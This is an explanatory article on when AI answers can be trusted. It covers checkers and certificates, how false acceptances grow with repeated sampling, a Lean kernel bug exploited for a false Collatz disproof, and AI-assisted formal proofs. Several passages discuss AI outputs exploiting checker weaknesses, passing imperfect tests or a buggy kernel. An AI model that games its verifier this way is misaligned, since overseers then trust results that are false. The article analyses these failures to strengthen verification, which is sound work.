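# Checked and unchecked AI answers: when an AI system's output can be trusted

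## What a checker guarantees and what it leaves open

Most AI systems release whatever their neural network produces, such as a forecast, a summary, a number or a proof in prose. This is an end-to-end neural answer. Nothing independent has tested it by exact rules, and the user's main reason to trust it is the system's record on earlier questions. Other systems first pass the answer to a second program, called a checker, which accepts or rejects it by fixed rules, regardless of who or what produced it. A system that releases only what a checker has accepted is a verified pipeline.

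If a language model states that 8051 = 83 × 97, and it gets 95 of 100 such questions right, the answer is probably correct. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that it is, regardless of the model's record or whether the model reasoned, guessed or copied.

In September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is a 260-digit number from a list that the company RSA Security published as a challenge in 1991. Each number on the list is the product of two secret primes, and RSA encryption protects messages because such primes are hard to recover. Lu said almost nothing about his method beyond a remark about "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* pointed out that anyone could still confirm the result with one division.

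### Soundness and its conditions

A checker is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it eventually accepts everything that is correct. A checker can easily have one property without the other. Casting out nines, a schoolroom test of multiplication, replaces each number with the sum of its digits, repeating until one digit remains. To check that 83 × 97 = 8051, the test reduces 83 to 2 and 97 to 7, then multiplies these to get 14, which reduces to 5. The digits of 8051 also reduce to 5, so the test accepts the answer. Casting out nines is complete because it never rejects a correct product. But swapping two digits doesn't change their sum, so the test would also accept the wrong answer 8015, which means it is not sound.

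*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) traces casting out nines back to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra and shows how to repair it. The test compares remainders after division by 9. If the checker instead divides by a prime picked at random from a large enough range, the user can make the probability of accepting a wrong product as low as desired. Soundness in the strict sense means that this probability is zero. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that rejects everything never accepts an error. A claim of soundness should therefore be reported with the system's coverage, the share of questions it answers.

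Soundness is relative to a formal statement, the exact claim that the checker tests (for software, usually called a specification). Suppose the formal statement in the example is "these two whole numbers multiply to 8051". Then 1 × 8051 passes too. A user who wanted the number broken into smaller parts needs a stricter statement, with both factors greater than 1. A user who wanted prime factors needs a still stricter one, because multiplying 83 by 97 doesn't show that either is prime. If the checker accepts 1 × 8051 when the user wanted something else, the mistake is in the formal statement, not the checker. Statement fidelity is whether a formal statement means what people take it to mean, and in research mathematics it can take a specialist to judge.

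The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted answer to be correct, including the checking program, the compiler that translated it, and the chip that runs it. McConnell and colleagues' examples of failure include a version of Intel's Pentium processor that divided some numbers wrongly because a lookup table in the hardware was incomplete. Anyone who tested a factorization by division on that chip was relying on the table, probably without knowing it existed.

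An accepted answer is guaranteed to be right if the trusted base works and the formal statement captures what the user meant. Neither condition involves the neural network, which makes a checker attractive for AI systems, whose inner workings nobody can yet vouch for.

### Finding and checking

Checking an answer is useful because it often takes far less work than answering the question again. Sixteen days after Lu's post, by the count in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), the Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis factored a still larger challenge number. Weis had used the company's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, meaning 30 years of work for a single processor, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). The post that announced the result, *RSA-896* (Weis,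 2026), consists of little more than the number and its two 135-digit factors. Multiplying them by the school method takes some 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop finishes in far less than a second. This gap between factoring and checking depends on the factoring methods people know, and no one has proved that a fast one cannot exist.

A factorization serves as its own evidence. Other answers need something extra. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 8051 and 8633 is 97. Two divisions show that 97 divides both, but they leave open whether some larger number does as well. Now let the program add one line:

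14 × 8633 − 15 × 8051 = 97

Any number that divides both 8633 and 8051 also divides 14 × 8633 − 15 × 8051, which equals 97, so no common divisor can exceed 97. Since 97 divides both numbers, it is their greatest common divisor. The numbers 14 and −15 form a certificate, extra output that lets a checker confirm an answer without finding it again. McConnell and colleagues use the same construction, which a slightly extended version of Euclid's algorithm produces with almost no extra computation.

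In their general definition, a program receives an input x and returns an output y with a certificate w. The checker examines all three and accepts only if w proves that y stands in the required relation to x. The proof may depend on an assumption about x, which adds a second "if" that is easy to miss. Their example is searching a sorted list for a number. To show that the number is absent, the program points to two neighbouring entries, one smaller and one larger. If the program searches the list 2, 9, 4, 12 for 4, it stops at the neighbours 2 and 9 and reports that 4 is missing. The certificate has the required form, but the report is wrong because the list isn't sorted. Testing that assumption would mean reading the whole list, which the search was meant to avoid.

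Satisfiability solvers produce very different certificates for yes and no answers. These programs take a long list of conditions on true-or-false variables and determine whether any assignment meets them all. Engineers translate circuit design and scheduling problems into this form. If the answer is yes, the assignment is the certificate, and a checker tests it against each condition. A no answer has no assignment to check, so a modern solver outputs a proof that none exists. For example, the conditions "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B" cannot all be met, because the first two together force A to be true and the last two force it to be false. Each step in the proof follows a rule simple enough for a very small program to test.

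For large problems the proof can grow far longer than the list of conditions, and nobody knows a method that keeps it short in every case. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021), which deals with whether two networks have the same shape, repeats the usual recommendation that checking time grow only in proportion to the combined size of input, output and certificate. That is a good rule, but a checker that follows it can still be slow when the certificate is enormous. Producing a certificate can also take extra time. Linear-time programs can determine whether a network stays in one piece after the removal of any two points, but when McConnell and colleagues wrote, the fastest general method that also supplied a certificate needed time proportional to the square of the number of points.

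### From LCF to certifying algorithms

Computer scientists were already building systems on this principle in the early 1970s, when Robin Milner and collaborators at Stanford and Edinburgh developed LCF, a program for constructing proofs in formal logic. In LCF, a theorem is a value of a special data type, and only a handful of functions, one for each inference rule of the logic, can create such values. Users can write programs of any size that call these functions to search for proofs. A bug in a search program can make the search fail but cannot produce a false theorem, provided those functions are correct. In later proof assistants, users likewise need to trust only a small part, the kernel, which checks every proof step. Lean, the proof assistant used in much recent AI mathematics, has a kernel, but Lean has still accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about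 whole numbers.

In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to software from untrusted sources. In their scheme, proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program must attach a proof that the program obeys a safety policy, such as never accessing memory outside its own area. The receiving computer checks the proof before running the program, so the user doesn't have to trust the supplier. The policy is the formal statement being proved, and a program can satisfy it and still compute the wrong results.

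The third line of work began with an embarrassing bug in LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms maintained by Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher. In 1991 the library gained a program for testing whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper with no two lines crossing. The underlying algorithm was well known and proved correct, but in 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it in which no lines crossed. Finding the bug took some days. Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program answering such a question should justify its answer instead of returning only yes or no, and they rebuilt the test to do so. For a planar network, it now returns the layout, and the checker counts the points, lines and enclosed regions and tests whether the counts satisfy Euler's formula for planar networks. For a non-planar network,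 it identifies one of two small forbidden patterns inside the network.

In the early twentieth century, Kuratowski published a theorem guaranteeing that every non-planar network contains one of these patterns. Users don't need that theorem, only the much easier fact that a network containing such a pattern cannot be planar. McConnell and colleagues return to this point in many examples. It explains why soundness is often the easier property to establish, since the harder mathematics is needed only to show that a certificate always exists.

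*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) reports that the library adopted the approach throughout around 1995. After that, an error could go unnoticed only if a program produced a wrong output with an invalid certificate and the checker failed to reject it. These two failures rarely coincide by chance. The argument is weaker when the output comes from an AI system that makes thousands of attempts or was trained on the checker's verdicts, because both processes favour errors the checker misses.

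The checker's own correctness is therefore worth some effort. For years Mehlhorn's position was that checkers are simple enough to be assumed correct. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) offers a better approach, which is to prove the checking program correct with formal tools. This is feasible for a checker that fits on one page, but would be a major undertaking for the algorithm behind it. One must still trust the proof tools, the compiler and the hardware, but many other people use and test these.

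### Questions without a check

Most of what people ask AI systems is beyond the reach of such checkers. Some questions have no formal statement. Nobody has written exact rules for whether a summary is fair, a translation catches the tone or a business plan is wise, and a checker that measures a stand-in, such as length or shared vocabulary, would be sound only for the stand-in. Other questions are exact but concern the world. "More than five millimetres of rain will fall in Lyon tomorrow" is either true or false, but the evidence won't arrive until tomorrow. Claims about what illness a patient has or what a witness saw depend on observations that no program can derive from rules.

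Even in mathematics, a checker can't confirm every true answer. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, with rules a program can apply, leaves some true statements unprovable, so a pipeline that requires a proof in that system will never release them. Other questions, such as which opening move in chess is best, have exact answers, but nobody knows a certificate of manageable size for them.

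McConnell and colleagues prove that, in principle, any conventional program can supply certificates without becoming significantly slower, but their construction requires a formal proof that the program is correct. No one has such a proof for a neural network that answers open-ended questions, or even a statement of what it would have to prove.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), a survey of ways to improve a model's answers by using more computation, lists checkers that never accept an error as "not available for most domains". Its standard example of such a checker is a proof checker. Elsewhere, developers use imperfect checks. For code, these are usually unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes unit tests as a black-box approach that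 is less comprehensive than a proof checker and that passes some wrong programs and fails some correct ones.

### What an imperfect check is worth

Three numbers determine how far to trust an answer that has passed an imperfect check. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right before any check. Let c be the rate at which the check accepts right answers, and a the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, its false acceptance rate. Then

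P(right | accepted) = pc / (pc + (1 − p)a)

The numerator is the share of all answers that are right and pass. The denominator adds those that are wrong and pass.

A check that passes 90% of right answers (c = 0.9) and 5% of wrong ones (a = 0.05) looks strong. If the model gets 60% of questions right (p = 0.6), 10,000 answers include 6,000 right ones, of which 5,400 pass, and 4,000 wrong ones, of which 200 pass. About 96% of the accepted answers (5,400 of 5,600) are right. On harder questions, where the same model is right 1% of the time (p = 0.01), 10,000 answers include 100 right ones, of which 90 pass, and 9,900 wrong ones, of which 495 pass. About 15% of the accepted answers (90 of 585) are right.

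The check multiplies the odds of being right by c/a, here 18, whatever the question. Odds of 3 to 2 become 27 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 18 to 99, so an accepted answer is still probably wrong. To bring accepted answers on the hard questions up to 96%, the check would have to let through only about one wrong answer in 3,000. With a = 0, the formula gives 100% for any p above zero, so a sound checker makes even a very unreliable model safe to rely on for the formal statement. A low p then only means a longer wait for an accepted answer.

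Repeated attempts make the difference starker. Many systems let a model try again until something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calls the ratio above the "precision ceiling" and derives what happens over N attempts. Write s = pc + (1 − p)a for the chance that a single attempt passes. If attempts at the same question are independent, and the system releases one of the accepted answers at random, the probability that it releases a right answer is

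(pc / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor climbs towards 1 as attempts accumulate. The first never moves. With c = 0.9 throughout, the outcomes are these:

| p | a | Attempts | Releases a right answer | Releases a wrong answer | Releases nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 1 | 54% | 2% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 50 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 50 | 15% | 80% | 5% |
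| 0.01 | 0 | 50 | 36% | 0% | 64% |

On a hard question, a system that nearly always gives no answer after one attempt will usually give a wrong one if allowed 50. This effect is harder to see on a mix of easy and hard questions. If half the questions have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.01, the system answers 31% of them after one attempt each, and 11% of those answers are wrong. After 50 attempts, it has answered 98% of the questions, and 43% of its answers are wrong. The system answers the easy questions early and mostly correctly, so nearly all the answers accepted later are to hard questions.

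Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real code. They had each model write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They checked the programs with the original unit tests, then ran those that passed through a much larger set of tests. One false acceptance was a function that was meant to keep only the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. The share of false acceptances grew with the number of attempts, because most tasks were either easy or very hard for a given model. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model of the time.

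When the researchers counted a wrong program as four times as harmful as a right one was useful, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with no penalty for computation. Such a limit follows from the formula. With this weighting, an accepted answer is worth using only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. With c = 0.9 and a = 0.05, that requires p above roughly 18%, and if p is lower, the best number of attempts is zero.

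In practice, a depends on the model as well as the check. Iyengar found that 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, passed the original HumanEval tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. Better models make subtler mistakes. Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs from weaker models are nevertheless wrong more often. The two findings are consistent because the stronger model also starts from a much higher p. If a check accepts every right program, then with p = 0.9 and a = 0.31, 97% of accepted answers are right. On problems where the same model's p is 0.1, with the same a, the figure drops to 26%. Adding more checks of the same kind may not help, because a wrong answer that passes one tends to pass the others, as happens when language models serve as the judges. A false acceptance rate measured on last year's model, or on easy questions, can therefore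 be far too low for the hard questions that people now give a stronger model.

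## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted

A proof checker should never accept an invalid proof. In July 2026, a fault in Lean's kernel caused it to accept an invalid proof that the Collatz conjecture is false.

The Collatz conjecture says that a simple procedure, starting from any positive whole number, eventually reaches 1. If the number is even, it is halved. If it is odd, it is tripled and 1 is added. The same rule is then applied to the result. Starting from 6, the procedure gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Paulson (2026) notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that extensive testing has never produced an exception, and that settling the question would cause a sensation.

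### From tactics to a proof term

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. In ordinary programming languages, a compiler uses types to reject a program that passes text to a function that takes a number. Lean's types can also express claims such as "3 is odd", which means that some whole number k satisfies 3 = 2k + 1. An object of this type is a pair of a number k and a proof that the equation holds for k. The pair with k = 1 is a proof that 3 is odd. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, tries k = 2 in one of his slides, and Lean rejects the pair because 2 × 2 + 1 is not 3.

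A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Longer arguments combine such functions, and checking them mostly means confirming that every function receives an argument of the right type. The complete proof, called a proof term, can be enormous, so people rarely write one by hand. Instead they write tactics, short commands such as "simplify" or "use induction on n", which Lean's front end turns into a term. An AI system can also write tactics, as well as metaprograms, which run inside Lean and can construct terms directly. As in LCF, users don't have to trust any of this, because the kernel checks the finished term and is supposed to reject it if it is ill-formed.

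A proof can be well-formed but incomplete. An author can mark a gap with the word "sorry" and fill it later, or add an axiom that nobody else accepts. Lean's reference manual therefore recommends a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem, so the user can check for any beyond the three standard ones. The command doesn't re-examine the proof's steps, so it doesn't protect against a faulty kernel.

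### From Collatz to False

On 25 July Ramana Kumar, a specialist in verified proof checkers, published a repository containing a disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he produced with AI assistance. The disproof contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the repository to a short proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers. False is Lean's name for a statement that has no proof, so a kernel that accepts a proof of it is broken, whether or not the Collatz conjecture is true. According to de Moura's (2026) *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. They released a corrected version of Lean the same day and later tightened the kernel's check further.

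A proof of False is damaging because it makes every other statement provable. The programming tutorial *The Math Is Haunted* demonstrates this by adding the axiom 2 = 3 to Lean. Replacing each 2 with 3 turns 2 + 2 = 6 into 3 + 3 = 6, which Lean confirms, so Lean can now prove both that 2 + 2 = 6 and that it doesn't. Subtracting 2 from both sides of 2 = 3 gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by any number n gives 0 = n, so all numbers are equal and every equation between them holds.

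Any statement follows from False. A proof by cases must cover each way its starting assumption could be true. If the assumption is "n is even or n is odd", there are two cases. False can never be true, so a proof that starts from it has no cases to cover and is already complete. The same flaw would therefore have supported a proof that the Collatz conjecture is true.

Kumar used the flaw on purpose. Lean's release note of 28 July 2026 credits him with discovering it and describes how he showed that a proof could exploit it together with a separate bug in nanoda. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* adds that Kumar used it "cheekily" to launch his company, which relies on Candle, a proof checker he co-wrote that has itself been proved correct. The company therefore had a commercial interest in showing that an unverified kernel can fail. The paper also points out that anyone who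 reviewed the repository, including Claude, could see that the proof was cheating.

The AI model's role is less clear. About a week before Gopinathan's report, Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug and nanoda's developers had fixed it. According to de Moura, Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

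### The missing check

The flaw concerned inductive types, which Lean's users define by listing the ways to construct an object. The declaration for the natural numbers lists two, which say that zero is a number and that every number has a successor. The kernel generates new rules from such a declaration, including the principle of mathematical induction, and then relies on them as it does on the rest of its logic. If the kernel accepts a malformed declaration, those rules can be false.

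Some declarations are nested. In a family tree, for example, each person has a list of smaller family trees, so the definition of the type "tree" uses the type "list of trees". The kernel constructs an auxiliary type, in this case a list that holds only trees, and checks the two definitions together. In some unusual declarations, this translation dropped part of the original. The kernel checked only what remained, so the missing part could be ill-formed.

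De Moura classifies this as a programming mistake, not a hole in Lean's logic. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger it, because the front end makes the check that the kernel omitted. Only a metaprogram that sent its declaration straight to the kernel could trigger it. Some participants in the online discussion proposed restricting metaprograms. De Moura rejected this because the front end is not part of the trusted base, so the kernel has to catch ill-formed declarations by itself. Even if metaprograms were restricted, an attacker could bypass the front end by writing Lean's compiled files directly or altering the computer's memory.

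Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, blames the amount of work that Lean's kernel does. Proof assistants of the HOL family, which includes the main version of Isabelle, start from a few axioms of a simpler logic. They construct inductive types and recursive functions from these axioms, outside the kernel, and prove that the constructions have the expected properties. A mistake in a construction can make a definition fail, but it can't introduce a contradiction. Paulson concedes that this work is tedious, "like breaking rocks". Lean's kernel provides inductive types as part of the logic, so the code that handles them, including the awkward nested case, is part of the trusted base.

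The location of the July bug supports his argument. Lean's developers have not moved to a HOL logic, but part of their later work goes in the direction he favours. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that in August he released a tool that rebuilds any Lean inductive type from five basic ones and supplies proofs that the reconstruction follows the expected rules. Arthur Adjedj is separately simplifying the kernel's logic, which should leave fewer special cases to get wrong.

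### Why two checkers failed together

Breitner and his colleagues had long recommended exporting important proofs and checking them with several kernels, in the hope that a bug in one would be absent from the others. This was partly true in the July case, because nanoda made the check that the official kernel omitted. Nanoda accepted the disproof only because of an unrelated bug that was already fixed in the current version, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

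Agreement between two kernels is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who knows of a hole in each can write a single proof that passes through both. If each kernel accepted one flawed proof in 1,000 and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept about one flawed proof in a million. That estimate is reasonable for accidental errors but not for deliberate attacks. The official kernel's bug made such an attack easier. The kernel never examined one part of the declaration, so an attacker could fill that part with whatever the other kernel mishandled.

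A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug because its code for inductive types was a port of the official kernel's. Mario Carneiro is writing lean4lean in Lean together with a proof of its correctness, but the proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura says that completing that part would have revealed the mistake.

Two days after Gopinathan's report, Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's own kernel. He compared storing huge proof terms for such checkers to towing a spare car on every journey and finding that it breaks down too. De Moura's postmortem, published two days after Paulson's remarks, gives some evidence in favour of independent checkers. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. They found further programming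 mistakes, which they repaired in six sets of changes, and the external checker nanoda caught every one. Paulson's remark still holds as he worded it, because the AI search found these mistakes before nanoda was tested on them. But a user who ran both kernels would have been safe from them, and Lean's later release notes confirm that some of the bugs could get past even a check of an exported proof unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

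### The record of kernel bugs

Breitner says that before 2026, people had found very few bugs that let Lean's kernel accept a false theorem. Then AI models became good at looking for them. In March 2026, a search using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly named Coq, and none in Lean's official kernel. This doesn't show which system is more reliable, because the search of Rocq started from more precise expert tips.

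By July the search had also reached Lean's kernel. Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July, three days before Kumar published his disproof. Hulin's bug was less serious than Kumar's because it required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's release note of 22 July 2026, such a program already had "other, blunter, ways" to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator, a tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs, was immune to Hulin's bug but not to Kumar's.

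Older systems have had similar trouble. Paulson reports that Isabelle has had more soundness bugs than HOL Light or HOL4, two systems from the same family with very small kernels, but far fewer than "certain other systems". He traces several of Rocq's soundness bugs to the way its kernel handles recursive functions. These comparisons include only bugs that people have found, and people have searched some systems much harder than others. They don't measure what share of accepted proofs is false.

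For proofs written in good faith, that share is probably tiny. The flaws that de Moura describes, like Hulin's, could be reached only through metaprogramming, and a mathematician has no ordinary reason to send the kernel a malformed declaration. The share is less certain for proofs from an AI system under pressure to get them accepted, since exploiting a bug might be easier than finding a proof. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that this remained theoretical. He had seen AI agents try to exploit bugs in Lean only when explicitly asked to, in "publicity stunts" arranged to make an agent look sneaky. Breitner has worked on the repairs and on new checkers, so he is well placed to notice such attempts, but he may not see everything that models do while AI companies train them.

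### More kernels and better tests

Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included a command that exports a finished proof and rechecks it in a sandbox, an area closed off from the rest of the computer. The exported file contains the statements and proof terms, so the checker doesn't have to run the author's metaprograms. A stricter setting adds four other kernels (nanoda, lean4lean, and the newer con-leche and con-ron). As de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, this setting also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory instead of silently returning a wrong answer.

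Lean's developers also support the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests for competing kernels. Breitner counted 36 entries in December. Each kernel receives a "completeness" score for the valid proofs it accepts and a "soundness" score for the invalid ones it rejects. The experimental kernel sonanoda, for example, accepts 100 of 102 valid proofs and rejects all 49 invalid ones, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* page. These scores measure performance on a sample, so a kernel with a perfect soundness score could still accept an invalid proof outside it. The tests now cover the flaw behind the Collatz disproof, so they would expose any other kernel that has it.

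### A kernel with a proof of its own

Proving that a checking program is correct can rule out unknown bugs, which tests can't do. This was already an established idea for certifying algorithms, and Carneiro had been applying it to Lean for years. After the July bug, Breitner looked for a faster approach.

On 30 July Breitner asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in a small, separate system for set theory. This checker would not have been correct in general, but each proof it accepted would have come with an independent justification. Within a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which holds about 2.5 million lines of code. The extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it.

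He then turned to con-leche, a kernel written in Lean, with a single proof that covers everything it could accept. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner. The proof follows Carneiro's earlier set-theoretic model of Lean, which interprets each type as a set and each object of that type as an element of the set. False becomes the empty set. The proof shows that such a model exists for every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, that proof would have to be an element of the empty set, which has no elements.

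This prevents programming mistakes in the kernel, including mistakes like July's, from producing false theorems. Con-leche is still fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executing about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

### What the proof still assumes

The con-leche proof depends on the consistency of the set theory in which it builds its model. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so Lean cannot avoid every such assumption. Benjamin Werner and Carneiro had established that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if the standard axioms of set theory remain consistent when infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" are added, which are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) presents Werner's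 translation between Lean's kind of logic and set theory as reassurance for mathematicians used to set theory.

Two systems that are either both consistent or both inconsistent can still prove different theorems. But *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Lorenzo Bresolin and Marcello Mamino, 2026) proves that Lean's logic and the extended set theory agree on every statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Collatz conjecture is such a statement, so if Lean's logic really allowed a disproof of it, the extended set theory would too.

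The con-leche proof also depends on the official kernel, which checked it. This is circular, since people built con-leche because they had reason to doubt that kernel. The risk is limited, though, because a bug in the official kernel would matter here only if the con-leche proof happened to exploit it, and users can check the same proof with other kernels. Experts can also read a written account of the argument and judge whether it works. They still have to confirm that the formal theorem about con-leche expresses the property they care about, which no kernel can check.

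The compiler and the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs while it runs, are a further risk. A correct checking algorithm can return a wrong verdict if the compiler mistranslates it or the arithmetic library mishandles a large number. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated this danger in September with a runtime bug that made a bogus proof look checked. To reduce the risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Users of con-ron must still trust its compiler and runtime, and its proof also relies on Aeneas. But a user who runs both con-leche and con-ron is misled only if both go wrong on the same proof, and de Moura considers it very unlikely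 that the same bug exists in both compilers or runtimes.

Lean4lean may soon become a third verified kernel. In October de Moura expected its verification to take a few more months. By December Breitner had heard rumours that AI had completed the theoretical part, though nobody had published it.

The size of formal proofs and libraries has also become a problem. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to more than 13 million lines of Lean, another project exceeds 50 million, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says the present way of running external kernels won't scale to developments of that size. The developers are working on more compact export files and on kernels that recheck only what has changed. Con-leche and con-ron have already coped with a proof of 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann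 Hypothesis* (2026) lists both among the checkers that accepted it in November.

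## The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct, although nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain it from start to finish.

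The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Riemann extended the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

These zeros control how far the number of primes differs from the expected number. The usual estimate is about 78,628 primes below a million, which is 130 more than the actual 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes below any given number never grows much faster than that number's square root, which for a million is 1,000. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), and new claims to have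 proved it appear every year, almost all of them wrong.

Alpöge's archive contained 175,187 Lean files with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and almost no comments. The last file states five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and the other four are versions of it for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge decided not to publish.

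### Does the formal statement say the right thing?

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, his blog about Lean. He told readers to ask four questions about such a claim. Does the Lean statement say what mathematicians mean by the theorem? Does the code compile? Is the stated theorem really the one that the code proves? And does Lean accept the proof only because of a bug in its kernel?

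Buzzard illustrates the first question with a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. His version uses the natural numbers, which include 0 in Lean. The statement compiles, but it is false because a = b = c = 0 solves the equation. Anyone who tries to prove the statement will quickly find a mistake like this, so it is less dangerous than a mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove.

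Alpöge didn't write his own statement of the Riemann hypothesis. He used the one already in Mathlib, which Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces. In ordinary language it reads:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The second condition removes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, with n + 1 in place of n because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The third excludes s = 1, where the sum becomes infinite and the zeta function has no value. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value there, and the third condition keeps that made-up value from affecting the hypothesis.

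A mathematician can check these conditions in a few minutes. The symbol ζ is harder to check because it stands for a definition elsewhere in Mathlib that depends on many others. If that definition mistakenly described a function with no zeros, the hypothesis would be trivially true. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how the definition and the formal statement entered Mathlib. The paper appeared in July 2025, 16 months before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have shaped the definition to suit his proof. The same project used the library's zeta and L-functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem that sequences like 3, 7, 11, 15, ... contain infinitely many primes, which would probably have been impossible with a badly wrong definition.

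In 1984 Guy Robin showed that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ × n × ln ln n, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, just under the limit of about 39,878. Maier reports that volunteers later combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to get a checked proof of Robin's inequality. The inequality doesn't involve the zeta function, so a reader who doubts Mathlib's definition of ζ can start from the inequality and use Robin's published theorem to derive the Riemann hypothesis.

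Few research results can be checked this easily. Some formal statements need thousands of lines of new definitions because Mathlib doesn't yet contain the objects they describe. A reader has to examine those definitions before relying on a successful check.

### Does the code compile?

A large library can be hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also advises compiling AI-generated code in a sandbox, because it could in theory delete a user's files.

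Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled all 175,187 of Alpöge's modules without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the same result from the University of Waterloo a day later, and the communities counted dozens of successful builds. Volunteers also built the archive in a sandbox without network access, and the exported proof was identical to the original.

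### Does it prove that statement?

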